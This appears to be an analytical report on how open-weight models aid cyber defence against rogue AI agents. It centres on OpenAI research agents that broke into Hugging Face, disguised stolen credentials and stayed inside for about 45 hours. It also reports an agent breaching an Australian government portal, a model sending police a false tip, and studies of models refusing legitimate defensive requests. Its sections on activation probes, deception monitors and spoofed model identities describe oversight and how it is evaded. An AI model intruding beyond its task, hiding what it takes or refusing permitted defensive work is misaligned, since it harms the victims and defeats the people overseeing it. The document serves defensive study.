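OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It had already blocked ExploitGym from running, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job using that family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the intrusion, along with any models derived from it. In a 28 July update to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. A little-used version from the same family was still available until OpenAI shut it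 down on 29 July. Although OpenAI had sole control of the weights, it needed nine days after learning what its agents had done to find and shut down every version.

### Working out what the agents had done

After cutting the agents off, Hugging Face still had to find out what they had taken. It needed to know which credentials they had seen, because an intruder who leaves with a working password can come back. It also had to separate the few steps that had succeeded from thousands that had failed. It had its own logs and some of the agents' logs, which it had recovered from an outside machine they had used as a base. Without the recovered logs, it would have had much less to analyse, whatever model it used.

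The replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) contains 17,613 actions, which the company sorted into about 6,280 groups. An analyst who spent one minute on each action would need more than seven 40-hour weeks, and one minute on each group would still take about 105 hours. Forty-four percent of the actions fell on 11 July alone.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models at the time. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company later identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". That is a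 milder claim than the one Hugging Face made in its July disclosure, that the attempt did not work.

The team then switched to running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It used Nvidia's quantised copy, in which each weight takes up less memory. Nvidia could make this copy because the model's weights were public. Hugging Face built analysis agents on the model and ran them over the whole log to reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched.

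The intruding agents had disguised much of the data they moved. With GLM-5.2's help, Hugging Face worked out the disguise and found about four times as many exposed secrets as an ordinary search of the logs had. This directly helped contain the intrusion, because Hugging Face could cancel only the passwords it knew were stolen. Because it ran the model in-house, it also did not have to send those passwords to another company.

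Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days. The full log existed only once the agents had stopped, so most of the time saved must have come after the break-in was over. GLM-5.2 did not shorten the attack, but it helped Hugging Face learn sooner what it had lost, which is a substantial benefit.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and called closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack, since they may flag the defender's account or refuse to examine malicious code. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, also went further, saying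 that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security".

In this instance, the safeguards hindered Hugging Face because they did not distinguish a known company investigating its own servers from an anonymous user. A provider can correct that without dropping its safeguards for everyone. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme after the incident. If Hugging Face had belonged to such a scheme beforehand, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, though it would still have had to send the evidence to an outside provider.

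### Where open weights made a difference

| Stage | Who acted | Access they relied on | Did open weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at OpenAI | OpenAI, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July | Alarms on its own network | No |
| Detection at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Its own logs and a language model that sorts alerts | Unclear, since the company did not name that model in its disclosure |
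| Protecting Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, from 13 July | Control of its own servers and passwords | Indirectly, by showing which passwords to cancel |
| Forensic analysis | Hugging Face | Its own logs, the agents' recovered logs and self-hosted GLM-5.2 | Yes |
| Identifying the source | Both companies, on 20 July | Stolen credentials that both had found | No |
| Stopping the agents | OpenAI, from 19 to 29 July | Control of the evaluation and the weights | No, and closed weights made it easier |
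| Finding the cause | OpenAI, with METR and Redwood Research | Records of the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI held | No |
| Repair | Hugging Face, OpenAI and the package server's vendor | Their own code and settings | No |

The clear "yes" in the table is justified because Hugging Face had the evidence and staff it needed, and the obstacle was a hosted model's refusals. Forlini's early report also credited GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face's disclosure mentions the model only for the analysis.

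The longer delays had other causes. Two weeks passed between OpenAI's June alarm and the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server. In that time, OpenAI judged that a run could continue and later restarted its evaluations. The agents then had about 45 hours inside Hugging Face, partly because an alarm that should have paged someone did not. Another week passed before either company knew where the attack had come from. OpenAI needed better monitoring and clearer rules on when to stop a run, and Hugging Face needed an alarm that paged staff, none of which a downloadable model provides.

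The incident is a poor test of whether weights are as useful to outsiders as source code. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 and used it to read logs, but did not have to inspect the model or fix a fault in it. Nvidia's quantised copy was the closest example of modifying a model as a programmer would modify code. The misbehaving models were closed, and METR and Redwood Research could study their behaviour because OpenAI gave them access. If the research model had been open-weight, they would not have needed permission, but OpenAI could not have restricted access to it.

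### The limits of a single case

Nobody compared GLM-5.2 with a hosted model under trusted access or with experienced analysts using ordinary tools. A fair test would give all three the same logs, then count how many stolen secrets each found and how long it took. Hugging Face's fourfold gain was over a plain search of the logs, so it doesn't show how well another model would have done. A good analyst who worked out the disguise could presumably have written a short program to undo it throughout the logs. The logs still exist, so Hugging Face could run this test if a provider of hosted models agreed to take part.

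The estimate that open models saved days also comes from Hugging Face, the victim. In July noze pointed out that no outside investigator had yet confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI has since confirmed much of the break-in from its own records. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two teams made contact. OpenAI sells closed models, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate this, but it could not judge how long the work would have taken by other means.

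Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the answer because its business depends on open models. Delangue had already spoken out against restricting them in the United States. Four days after the disclosure, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on the company's site, urged every corporate security team to learn from the refusals and offered a guide to self-hosting an open model. None of this makes the account false, and Hugging Face also published embarrassing facts, such as the alarm that failed to page anyone. But the interest does affect which cases people hear about, since a company whose hosted model analyzed the logs without refusing would have little reason to write about it.

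## Detecting a misbehaving agent and identifying its model

Three parties may notice that an AI agent is misbehaving. The victim sees what the agent does on the victim's systems, such as logins, requests and commands. The operator, who set the agent running, sees the agent's instructions and what its tools did. If the agent uses a hosted model, the provider sees the model's text input and output, including the reasoning it writes before it acts.

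One organisation can fill two of these roles. In the July intrusion, OpenAI was both operator and provider, while Hugging Face, the victim, could describe only "an autonomous agent framework", as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out. When an operator hosts an open-weight model itself, no provider monitors it. But open-weight models also give victims and careful operators tools that they can run on their own machines.

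### Writing the rules that catch an intruder

Many organisations find intruders with detection rules. Their computers and cloud services send logs to a central store, and a rule is a saved search that raises an alert whenever an entry matches. To write one, an engineer reads a report on a new kind of attack, works out which of several hundred log tables would show it, searches them to check, and drafts the rule. A victim could give this work to a self-hosted model.

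*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 open-weight and seven closed models on CTI-REALM, a benchmark of 50 tasks built on staged intrusions into Linux machines, cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. A model earns credit at five stages, and the final detection counts for 65% of the score.

The benchmark originally allowed 70 messages per task, and a model that ran out scored zero for the whole task, including stages it had already passed. With this limit, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 0.69 out of 1, only 0.01 more than the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is too small a difference to rank one above the other. Garg and colleagues then raised the limit to 300 so that every model could finish. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had run out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks, rose from 0.51 to 0.62,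 and GLM-5.3 Flash moved into first place.

| Model | Weights | Overall score | Final query, when run | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Open | 0.74 | 0.70 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.72 | 0.70 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | 0.78 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | 0.71 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.68 | 0.74 | At least $9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 0.65 | 0.75 | $24 |
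| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 0.55 | 0.75 | At least $0.28 |

Garg and colleagues claim only that the best open models match the best closed ones. When they ran GLM-5.3 Flash on all 50 tasks with the 300-message limit, rather than rerunning only the tasks it hadn't finished, it scored 0.70, which would have placed it third.

The fourth column matters more to a defender than the overall score. The benchmark grades only the results a model pastes into its answer and never runs the search the model submits. Garg and colleagues ran the searches themselves on the 36 tasks where the answer key worked, and measured how closely the returned events matched the attack. The median closed model scored 0.71 and the median open one 0.57, so the typical open model is clearly behind, though the best open models are close.

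GLM-5.3 Flash matched Claude Opus 5 at a twenty-fifth of the price, but the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote better final searches than either and may have cost even less, so cheap detection work doesn't depend on open weights. Luna's cost figure is a minimum because OpenAI publishes no price for part of the usage. All the figures use list prices for model calls, so they don't show what self-hosting would cost.

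The rules were far from complete. The median model's searches missed about a quarter of the attack's events, and about a third of what they returned was not in the reference answer. Even a correct rule doesn't help if nobody acts on the alert, as happened at Hugging Face over the July weekend.

### Monitoring a model from the inside

An operator can watch an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble if the model returns that reasoning as readable text. All 19 open-weight models that Garg and colleagues tested did so. Of the seven closed models, four encrypted their reasoning, two withheld it and one did not reason at its default setting. A company running an agent on a model with encrypted or withheld reasoning has to trust the provider to watch it.

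Weights also make a second kind of monitoring possible. As a model reads or writes each token (a word or part of a word), its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small program that uses these numbers to estimate whether something harmful is under way. Developers train the probe on the model's activations from many examples labelled harmful or harmless. Since the model already computes the activations, the probe adds little computation, and it can raise an alarm before the model finishes a sentence.

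Customers of an ordinary hosted service cannot run probes on a model's activations, because the service returns only text. Google can build probes for its closed model, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. Any operator of an open-weight model can do the same. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library that runs probes inside the software that serves a model, where they can stop a request before the next token appears.

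Some of the strongest results of 2025 came from outside researchers using an open-weight model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained simple probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to recognise deception. In their tests, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat. The team still judged the probes too weak as a robust defence.

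For cyberattacks, the best figures come from *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Reflection AI, built their probe for the company's own model, Beam. They divided long agent sessions into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks. They compared it with a text monitor, Kimi K3, and set both to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, reading the same sessions, caught 72.7%.

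That comparison favours the probe, which was trained on a million examples of the policy it was enforcing, while Kimi K3 had only a written prompt. An AI judge labelled both the training and the test chunks, and Alfano and colleagues excluded chunks where its label was uncertain, so the 93.1% figure measures agreement with the judge on clear cases. The gap nearly closed on single requests from another benchmark, where the probe caught 78.7% and Kimi K3 caught 75.5%. Kimi K3 also raised about half as many false alarms there.

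The probe's other results suggest that it is useful in practice. It flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%), which is tolerable for a small team but would mean 560 false alarms a day on a service with 100,000 daily sessions. Running it on a separate chip slowed Beam's output by 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards. When flagged attacks were counted as blocked, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, although at least one successful attack went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attackers had never faced the probe, so they could not adapt to it. The team also did not test a model that was itself trying to avoid detection, which matters more for rogue agents than for misuse by customers.

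These monitors help an operator who wants to know if its agent is misbehaving, but an extortion gang hosting the same model will not run them.

### Attacks that only a provider would notice

A provider can see patterns across many requests and accounts that no single victim could see. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a spying campaign in its own service. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. The group had split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Over about ten days Anthropic mapped the operation, closed the accounts, and alerted victims and the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly in November.

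If the group had hosted an open-weight model itself, no model provider would have had the group's requests to examine. Each victim would have seen only its own part of the campaign. A cloud company that rents out accelerators knows who pays for them, but it doesn't ordinarily read the output of customers' models.

Outsiders sometimes find such campaigns by luck. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an attacker accidentally left its session logs and configuration files exposed, and researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks learned from them that it was using a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so the attacker may have been using a hosted service whose provider could have noticed the attack. If the attacker was hosting the model itself, the exposed files were outsiders' only view of the agent's side of the attack.

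This difference also skews the record of known attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) relies on security analyses by AI companies for its statement that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Those companies can examine misuse of their own services in detail, so published cases probably under-represent self-hosted models. The small number of known attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that few occur.

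### How long victims waited to hear

A provider's records help a victim only if the provider checks them and shares what it finds. Two incidents in 2026 show that this can be slow even when a developer runs its own closed model and holds all the logs.

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there opened the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine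 days after the email was sent.

The agency therefore waited 83 days for the email. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach, and then at least 29 to tell the agency. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged it should have done more to notify the government promptly. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach a new kind of cyber incident, which may explain why the company was slow to find it but hardly explains the month-long delay in notifying the agency.

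The other case did less damage. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not filling in forms.

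The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Open weights would not have shortened either wait. Services Australia needed to know where to look, and having a copy of OpenAI's model would not have helped with that. Provider records were still useful, since the agency learned of the breach from OpenAI's late search and might otherwise never have heard of it. Anthropic acted much faster against the spying campaign, where it was watching customers for abuse. In the two 2026 cases, the developers were running their own agents and found the problem only in hindsight. An operator that self-hosts an open-weight model can be just as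 slow, and it has no provider to find what it misses.

### Identifying the model from its behaviour

A victim that has detected an intruding agent may want to know which model is behind it. Models have characteristic wording and layout, which sometimes appear in what an agent leaves on the systems it attacks. Identifying the model is difficult because the victim sees only the agent's requests and commands, and can't question the model or read its conversation.

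Pasquini and colleagues avoid this problem with decoy services. One of them appears to hold passwords for an electricity network. To connect, the agent must state which model it runs on, supposedly as part of the service's normal procedure. To get the passwords, it must then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing a change. Software counts the short sequences of characters in these texts and compares the counts with those in samples from known models.

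Simply asking an agent which model it is works surprisingly well. Agents often name the wrong model at first, usually an old one, and 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The decoy rejects such answers and asks again. Taking the first plausible answer identified the right model in 84% to 90% of attacks, depending on the service. Writing style alone identified it in 45% of attacks on one service and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing. Combining the two methods identified it in 90% to 92% of attacks.

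Asking an agent which model it is can fail if the attacker has told it to lie. In a smaller test with six models, agents given a false name used it 92% of the time, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identification by writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Pasquini and colleagues suggest believing a declared name only if the defender has writing samples from that model, which brought the combined accuracy of the two methods back to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models the defender had no samples from. An attacker who chose the name of a sampled model would presumably still be believed.

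The same approach can identify the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. For example, some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, and some wait longer than others for a slow command to finish. A decoy that tested for such differences correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of attacks.

Public weights make this work somewhat easier, because the defender has to run many practice attacks to collect samples, and the most capable closed models refuse to carry them out. Pasquini and colleagues could include Claude Opus 5 only because they belonged to a trusted access scheme. But once they had the samples, closed models were no harder to recognise than open ones. The combined method identified Opus 5 correctly 95% of the time and Grok 4.6 every time, compared with 94% for the open-weight Kimi K3.

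*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that investigators can identify a model more reliably with full access to its internals than with its outputs alone. But they need that access to the suspect copy, which sits on the attacker's computer. Having the public version can help them design better tests, although *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that such access does not guarantee higher accuracy.

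Having a model's weights also helps an attacker hide. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists things that make a model harder to identify from its behaviour, including randomness in its output and changes to its standing instructions or refusal policy. A hosted model's user controls some of these, while someone with the weights controls them all and can also fine-tune the model. A defender may also face a model for which nobody outside its developer has samples, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI's unreleased research model.

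### From the model to the operator

Correctly identifying the model that carried out an attack does not reveal who was behind it, as Pasquini and colleagues note. Knowing the model can help defenders connect attacks over time and test their protections against it, but thousands of people may be using the same model for unrelated work.

How much identifying the model helps investigators depends on where the model runs. Suppose a hospital finds that the agent that attacked it was probably Claude Opus 5. It can send Anthropic the times of the attack and some of the text the agent wrote, and Anthropic can search its records for a matching account. The account may be under a false name or use a stolen card, but it gives investigators a lead, and Anthropic can close it. If the agent was Kimi K3, the hospital can ask Moonshot to search the logs of its own service, and perhaps ask other companies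 that host the model, but none of them has a record of what someone does with a downloaded copy.

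## Analysing the evidence with a self-hosted model

Once a victim knows that an agent has been inside its systems, someone has to read the logs and work out what the agent did. The case for open models is strongest at this stage, the only one where open weights clearly made a difference in the July intrusion. Advocates claim that an open-weight model refuses fewer of a responder's requests, that a responder can run it without showing the evidence to anyone else, and that nobody can cut off the responder's access to it. Hugging Face got all of these benefits at once when it switched to GLM-5.2, so its experience doesn't show which of them depend on openness.

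### How often models refuse defenders

The fullest figures on refusals come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from the competition, all of them legitimate, and counted 291 refusals. Their software searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals. It also counted vague advice that avoided the question, so not all 291 were outright refusals.

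| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o (closed) | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| About system hardening (closing off weak settings) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

Llama, the open model, refused about a third as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it still refused one legitimate request in fifteen. GPT-4o's rate was closer to Llama's than to Sonnet's. With only one open model in the comparison, the differences may reflect how cautious each developer was in 2024, when all three models came out, rather than whether the model was open. Hugging Face still ran into such refusals in July 2026, but the rates for current models are probably different.

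The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues also tested whether classifiers could pick out the refused request from a pair in which the other was accepted. A classifier that used the overall meaning of the text was right about 83% of the time. One that used only the presence of the suspicious words or a claim of authorisation was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were apparently reacting to a general resemblance to attacks, so avoiding a few words would help a defender only to a limited extent.

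The models refused students more often when they said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those without one. When a request had both a claim of authorisation and a suspicious word, they refused half the time. This may be because students mentioned their authority mainly when a request already sounded dangerous. Campbell and colleagues checked this by rewording refused requests to leave out the claim, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may accept it on a second try. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

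The zero refusals for log analysis are awkward for advocates of open models, since Hugging Face was trying to read logs. A student may paste in a few lines about failed logins, but Hugging Face was probably refused because it submitted large amounts of real attack code, which makes its task closer to malware analysis. If so, victims of serious intrusions will meet the most refusals, and people who want help with routine logs will hardly notice the problem.

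Refusals also cause more trouble when an agent does the analysis. A student whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent working through thousands of log entries overnight may skip the ones its model refuses and then report that it has finished. A responder who uses agents therefore needs a count of the entries that went unanalysed, whichever model the agents use.

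### Whether fewer refusals mean better help

Some people publish copies of well-known open models with the refusals removed, often under the label "abliterated". If refusals hold defenders back, these copies should do better defensive work than the originals.

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, July 2026) compared original and modified versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Refusals hardly mattered on the easier tasks, such as deciding whether code was vulnerable. Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time. The modified versions were somewhat better at pointing to the vulnerable line, but no version was right often enough to save a defender much work. The modified Gemma's first guess was right 10.1% of the time, up from 9.0% for the original, and the modified Qwen's was right 7.0% of the time, up from 4.1%.

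The difference was larger when Li and colleagues asked Gemma to write patches. For each of 59 real flaws in Java programs, they requested a patch in three ways: as an ordinary code review, as a review with stated authorisation, and in the vocabulary of security professionals.

| Result of the 177 requests | Original Gemma | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reply contained a usable patch | 53 | 120 |
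| Program compiled with the patch | 16 | 58 |
| Patch blocked the known attack | 3 | 12 |
| Patch also passed the other tests | 2 | 6 |

Removing refusals more than doubled the number of usable patches, but very few patches from either version worked. The wording of the request explains much of the difference in usable patches. The original wrote 32 when asked for an ordinary code review, 13 when the request mentioned authorisation and 8 when it used security vocabulary. With the ordinary wording, the original completely repaired two flaws and the modified version repaired one. Li and colleagues used the ordinary wording again on 136 flaws in Python, C and C++, and the original repaired 13 while the modified version repaired 9. A developer can therefore recover most of the usable patches lost to refusals by asking for an ordinary code review. Rewording helps a forensic analyst less, because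 the logs still contain attack code.

In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) describe tests they ran in November on original and modified copies of two newer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. In one set of tasks, the models had to exploit known flaws in web applications. In the other, they had to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Defenders do such work to confirm that a reported flaw is real.

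| Model and task | Number of tasks | Original succeeded | Modified copy succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, web applications | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, crashing inputs | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM, web applications | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM, crashing inputs | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and it would no longer be if one of the modified copy's extra successes became a tie. In separate results from commercial providers, the original beat the modified model by 69 to 56 on the same 120 tasks. The providers may have run different copies with different test software, so their results don't invalidate the first ones, but defenders have little reason to expect a modified copy to do better than the original.

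Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked for refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the original models. They found none, though the excerpts left out most of the models' messages. In another test, they told the original models that the work was authorised and the targets isolated. DeepSeek's successes on web applications rose from 17 to 24, and GLM's fell from 23 to 21. Either change could be due to chance. The test showed no sign of the penalty for claiming authorisation that the students found in the 2024 models.

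Neither study had a model reconstruct an intrusion from logs, and a comparison on that task would be more informative than either study. For now, the evidence suggests that a responder who downloads a well-known open model can use it unmodified. Hugging Face did its analysis with GLM-5.2 and reported no need to remove anything from the model.

### Keeping the evidence in-house

The logs of an intrusion can contain working passwords, customers' names and much of the layout of the victim's network. Sending them to a model provider creates another copy that could leak, and a contract or privacy law may forbid it. Running a model on the victim's own machines avoids both problems, provided the intruder can't reach those machines too.

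A victim could instead use existing software to remove the secrets before sending the logs out. This would have worked poorly for Hugging Face, because such software can't mask a password it doesn't recognise, and the agents had disguised many of the passwords they took.

However, victims already share such evidence with forensic firms, the police and insurers. A hospital that can sign a confidentiality agreement with a forensic firm could in principle sign one with a model provider. Privacy is therefore a strong reason to self-host when the law forbids sharing the evidence or nobody has arranged a contract in time, and a weaker reason otherwise.

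Another reason to self-host is the volume of data. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, a post for the training organisation SANS, points out that forensic analysts process far more data than the ordinary customers for whom providers set prices and rate limits. She teaches a SANS course on local models, so she has some stake in their popularity, but she advises against using only local models because the leading hosted ones are usually better.

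### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the White House barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for all users. The suspension quickly affected security companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Earlier that month Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, and firms with access were using it to find flaws and test defences.

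Two days after the directive, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that the halt shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. She added that even a ban limited to foreign nationals would have disrupted security teams, which hire worldwide.

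As the episode showed, a hosted model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the customer. A company in the middle of an investigation on 12 June would have had to change tools, while a model on its own machines would have kept running. A government can't switch off a downloaded copy, but it can forbid people to use one, and a hospital would probably obey.

An open model would not have replaced what these customers lost. The executives complained about losing the best models, and open models trail those by months. The directive also covered only two models, so an investigator could have used an older Anthropic model or a rival company's model. The suspension had presumably ended, at least in part, by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried Fable on its logs. With a downloaded model, a responder will always have something to work with, but that is a smaller benefit than keeping the best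 tool.

Some security companies accept that a provider may sometimes have good reason to restrict a model. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security firm Sublime Security, saw no need to restrict Mythos yet, but he told Bloomberg Government that more capable models might one day justify it. A provider can't restrict an open-weight model once it has been released.

### Trusted access, emergency access and closed models on site

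Defenders of hosted models reply that providers can remove the obstacles without publishing any weights. One way is trusted access, which OpenAI gave Hugging Face after the attack. The provider has already vetted the customer, so the model doesn't have to judge whether a request is legitimate from text that anyone could type.

A user's stated purpose is an unreliable basis for deciding whether a model should help. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes two prompts that asked for the same actions, including extracting credentials and deleting audit logs. The prompts differed only in their stated intent, but three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Safeguards that work this way can refuse an honest defender who words a request badly and still help an attacker who lies convincingly.

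The accompanying paper, *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), proposes that providers ignore stated intent and rate what the request would do. They would rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, what harm could follow, how much expertise it would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. A request to explain captured attack code would presumably do well on these ratings, since an explanation carries out little of an attack. So far, experts have done the rating by hand. A working system would have to automate this and also deal with attackers who split a harmful job into harmless-looking requests, because the framework is applied to each request separately.

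Better refusal rules would not remove the limits of trusted access. The responder has to apply before the incident, and a provider can vet a well-known company more easily than a small clinic abroad. The responder also still has to send the evidence to the provider. Vetted users can still lose access if a model is withdrawn. Only organisations that Anthropic had approved could use Mythos, and they lost access when it was withdrawn.

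Emergency access would help victims who had not applied in time. A national cybersecurity agency could vouch for the victim, and the provider could open an account that allows analysis of attack code, records every request and expires after a few days. An impostor could pretend to be under attack, but would have to fool the agency as well, and the provider could close the account at any time.

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS who co-wrote a post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion, argues against relying on such arrangements. "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is," he wrote. The July attack supports his view, because the agents broke in on a Saturday and a procedure that depends on someone at the provider answering the telephone might not have started before Monday. But a responder who had prepared by testing a trusted account on samples of attack code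 before the incident would also have had a fallback, at least against refusals.

A provider could also install a closed model on the responder's own machines, under a contract that sets what the model may refuse. That would keep the evidence private without making the weights public. But it would increase the risk of someone stealing the weights, and the provider could no longer watch for misuse, so it would probably offer this only to large customers it trusts.

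| Arrangement | What limits the answers | Who sees the evidence | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, self-hosted | The model's own refusals, which the user can change | Only the responder | Nobody |
| Open-weight model on a provider's service | The model's refusals and the provider's rules | The responder and the provider | The provider, but another company may host the same model |
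| Closed model under trusted or emergency access | The provider's looser rules for vetted users | The responder and the provider | The provider, or a government that orders it to |
| Closed model on the responder's machines | The contract | Only the responder | The provider, if the contract allows it |

In the Hugging Face case, much of the benefit credited to openness came from self-hosting. The evidence stayed private because Hugging Face ran the model in-house, and a self-hosted closed model would have protected it equally well. If Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service, the stolen passwords would have gone to Z.ai. How often a model refuses requests depends on who sets the rules, and a provider can relax those rules.

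Open weights also let a responder download a model without anyone's permission, change it and keep it for as long as it is useful. This matters a great deal to an organisation that no provider knows, or one in a country that a provider doesn't serve, but little to a large bank that every provider would be glad to vet. Open weights may also be the only way, in practice, to self-host a strong model, since few closed providers have a reason to give customers their best weights.

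### What self-hosting demands

Small organisations are also the least able to use this freedom. The largest open models need dozens of accelerators, and the smaller ones still need a powerful machine. Zabihi and Pelaseyed ran GLM-5.3 Flash on four of Nvidia's B200 accelerators and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on eight H200s. They configured both models for very long inputs, so a responder who feeds in the logs piece by piece could manage with less hardware.

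Someone also has to operate the model and judge its findings. Hugging Face's staff work with AI models and could build analysis agents during an incident. DeGrazia's course teaches forensic analysts to install local models, build agents on them and fine-tune them, which suggests how much others have to learn first. A small organisation would do better to call a forensic firm or a public agency that keeps such a machine ready for many clients. The evidence would leave the organisation, but it would go to people who would have handled it anyway.

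A downloaded model may have hidden faults. Its developer, or anyone who altered the copy, could have trained it to overlook a certain kind of intrusion, and a user can't discover this by reading the weights. Gartner's *Open Secure AI Alliance Highlights Trade-Offs of Open-Weight Models for CISOs* (2026) warns security chiefs about the hosting, sovereignty and rogue-agent risks of open-weight models. Modified copies deserve particular suspicion because, as Zabihi and Pelaseyed stress, a publisher's label does not prove that removing refusals was the only change. The modified GLM they tested came with an older version of the file that arranges the model's input. The difference had no effect in their checks, but few users would have noticed it.

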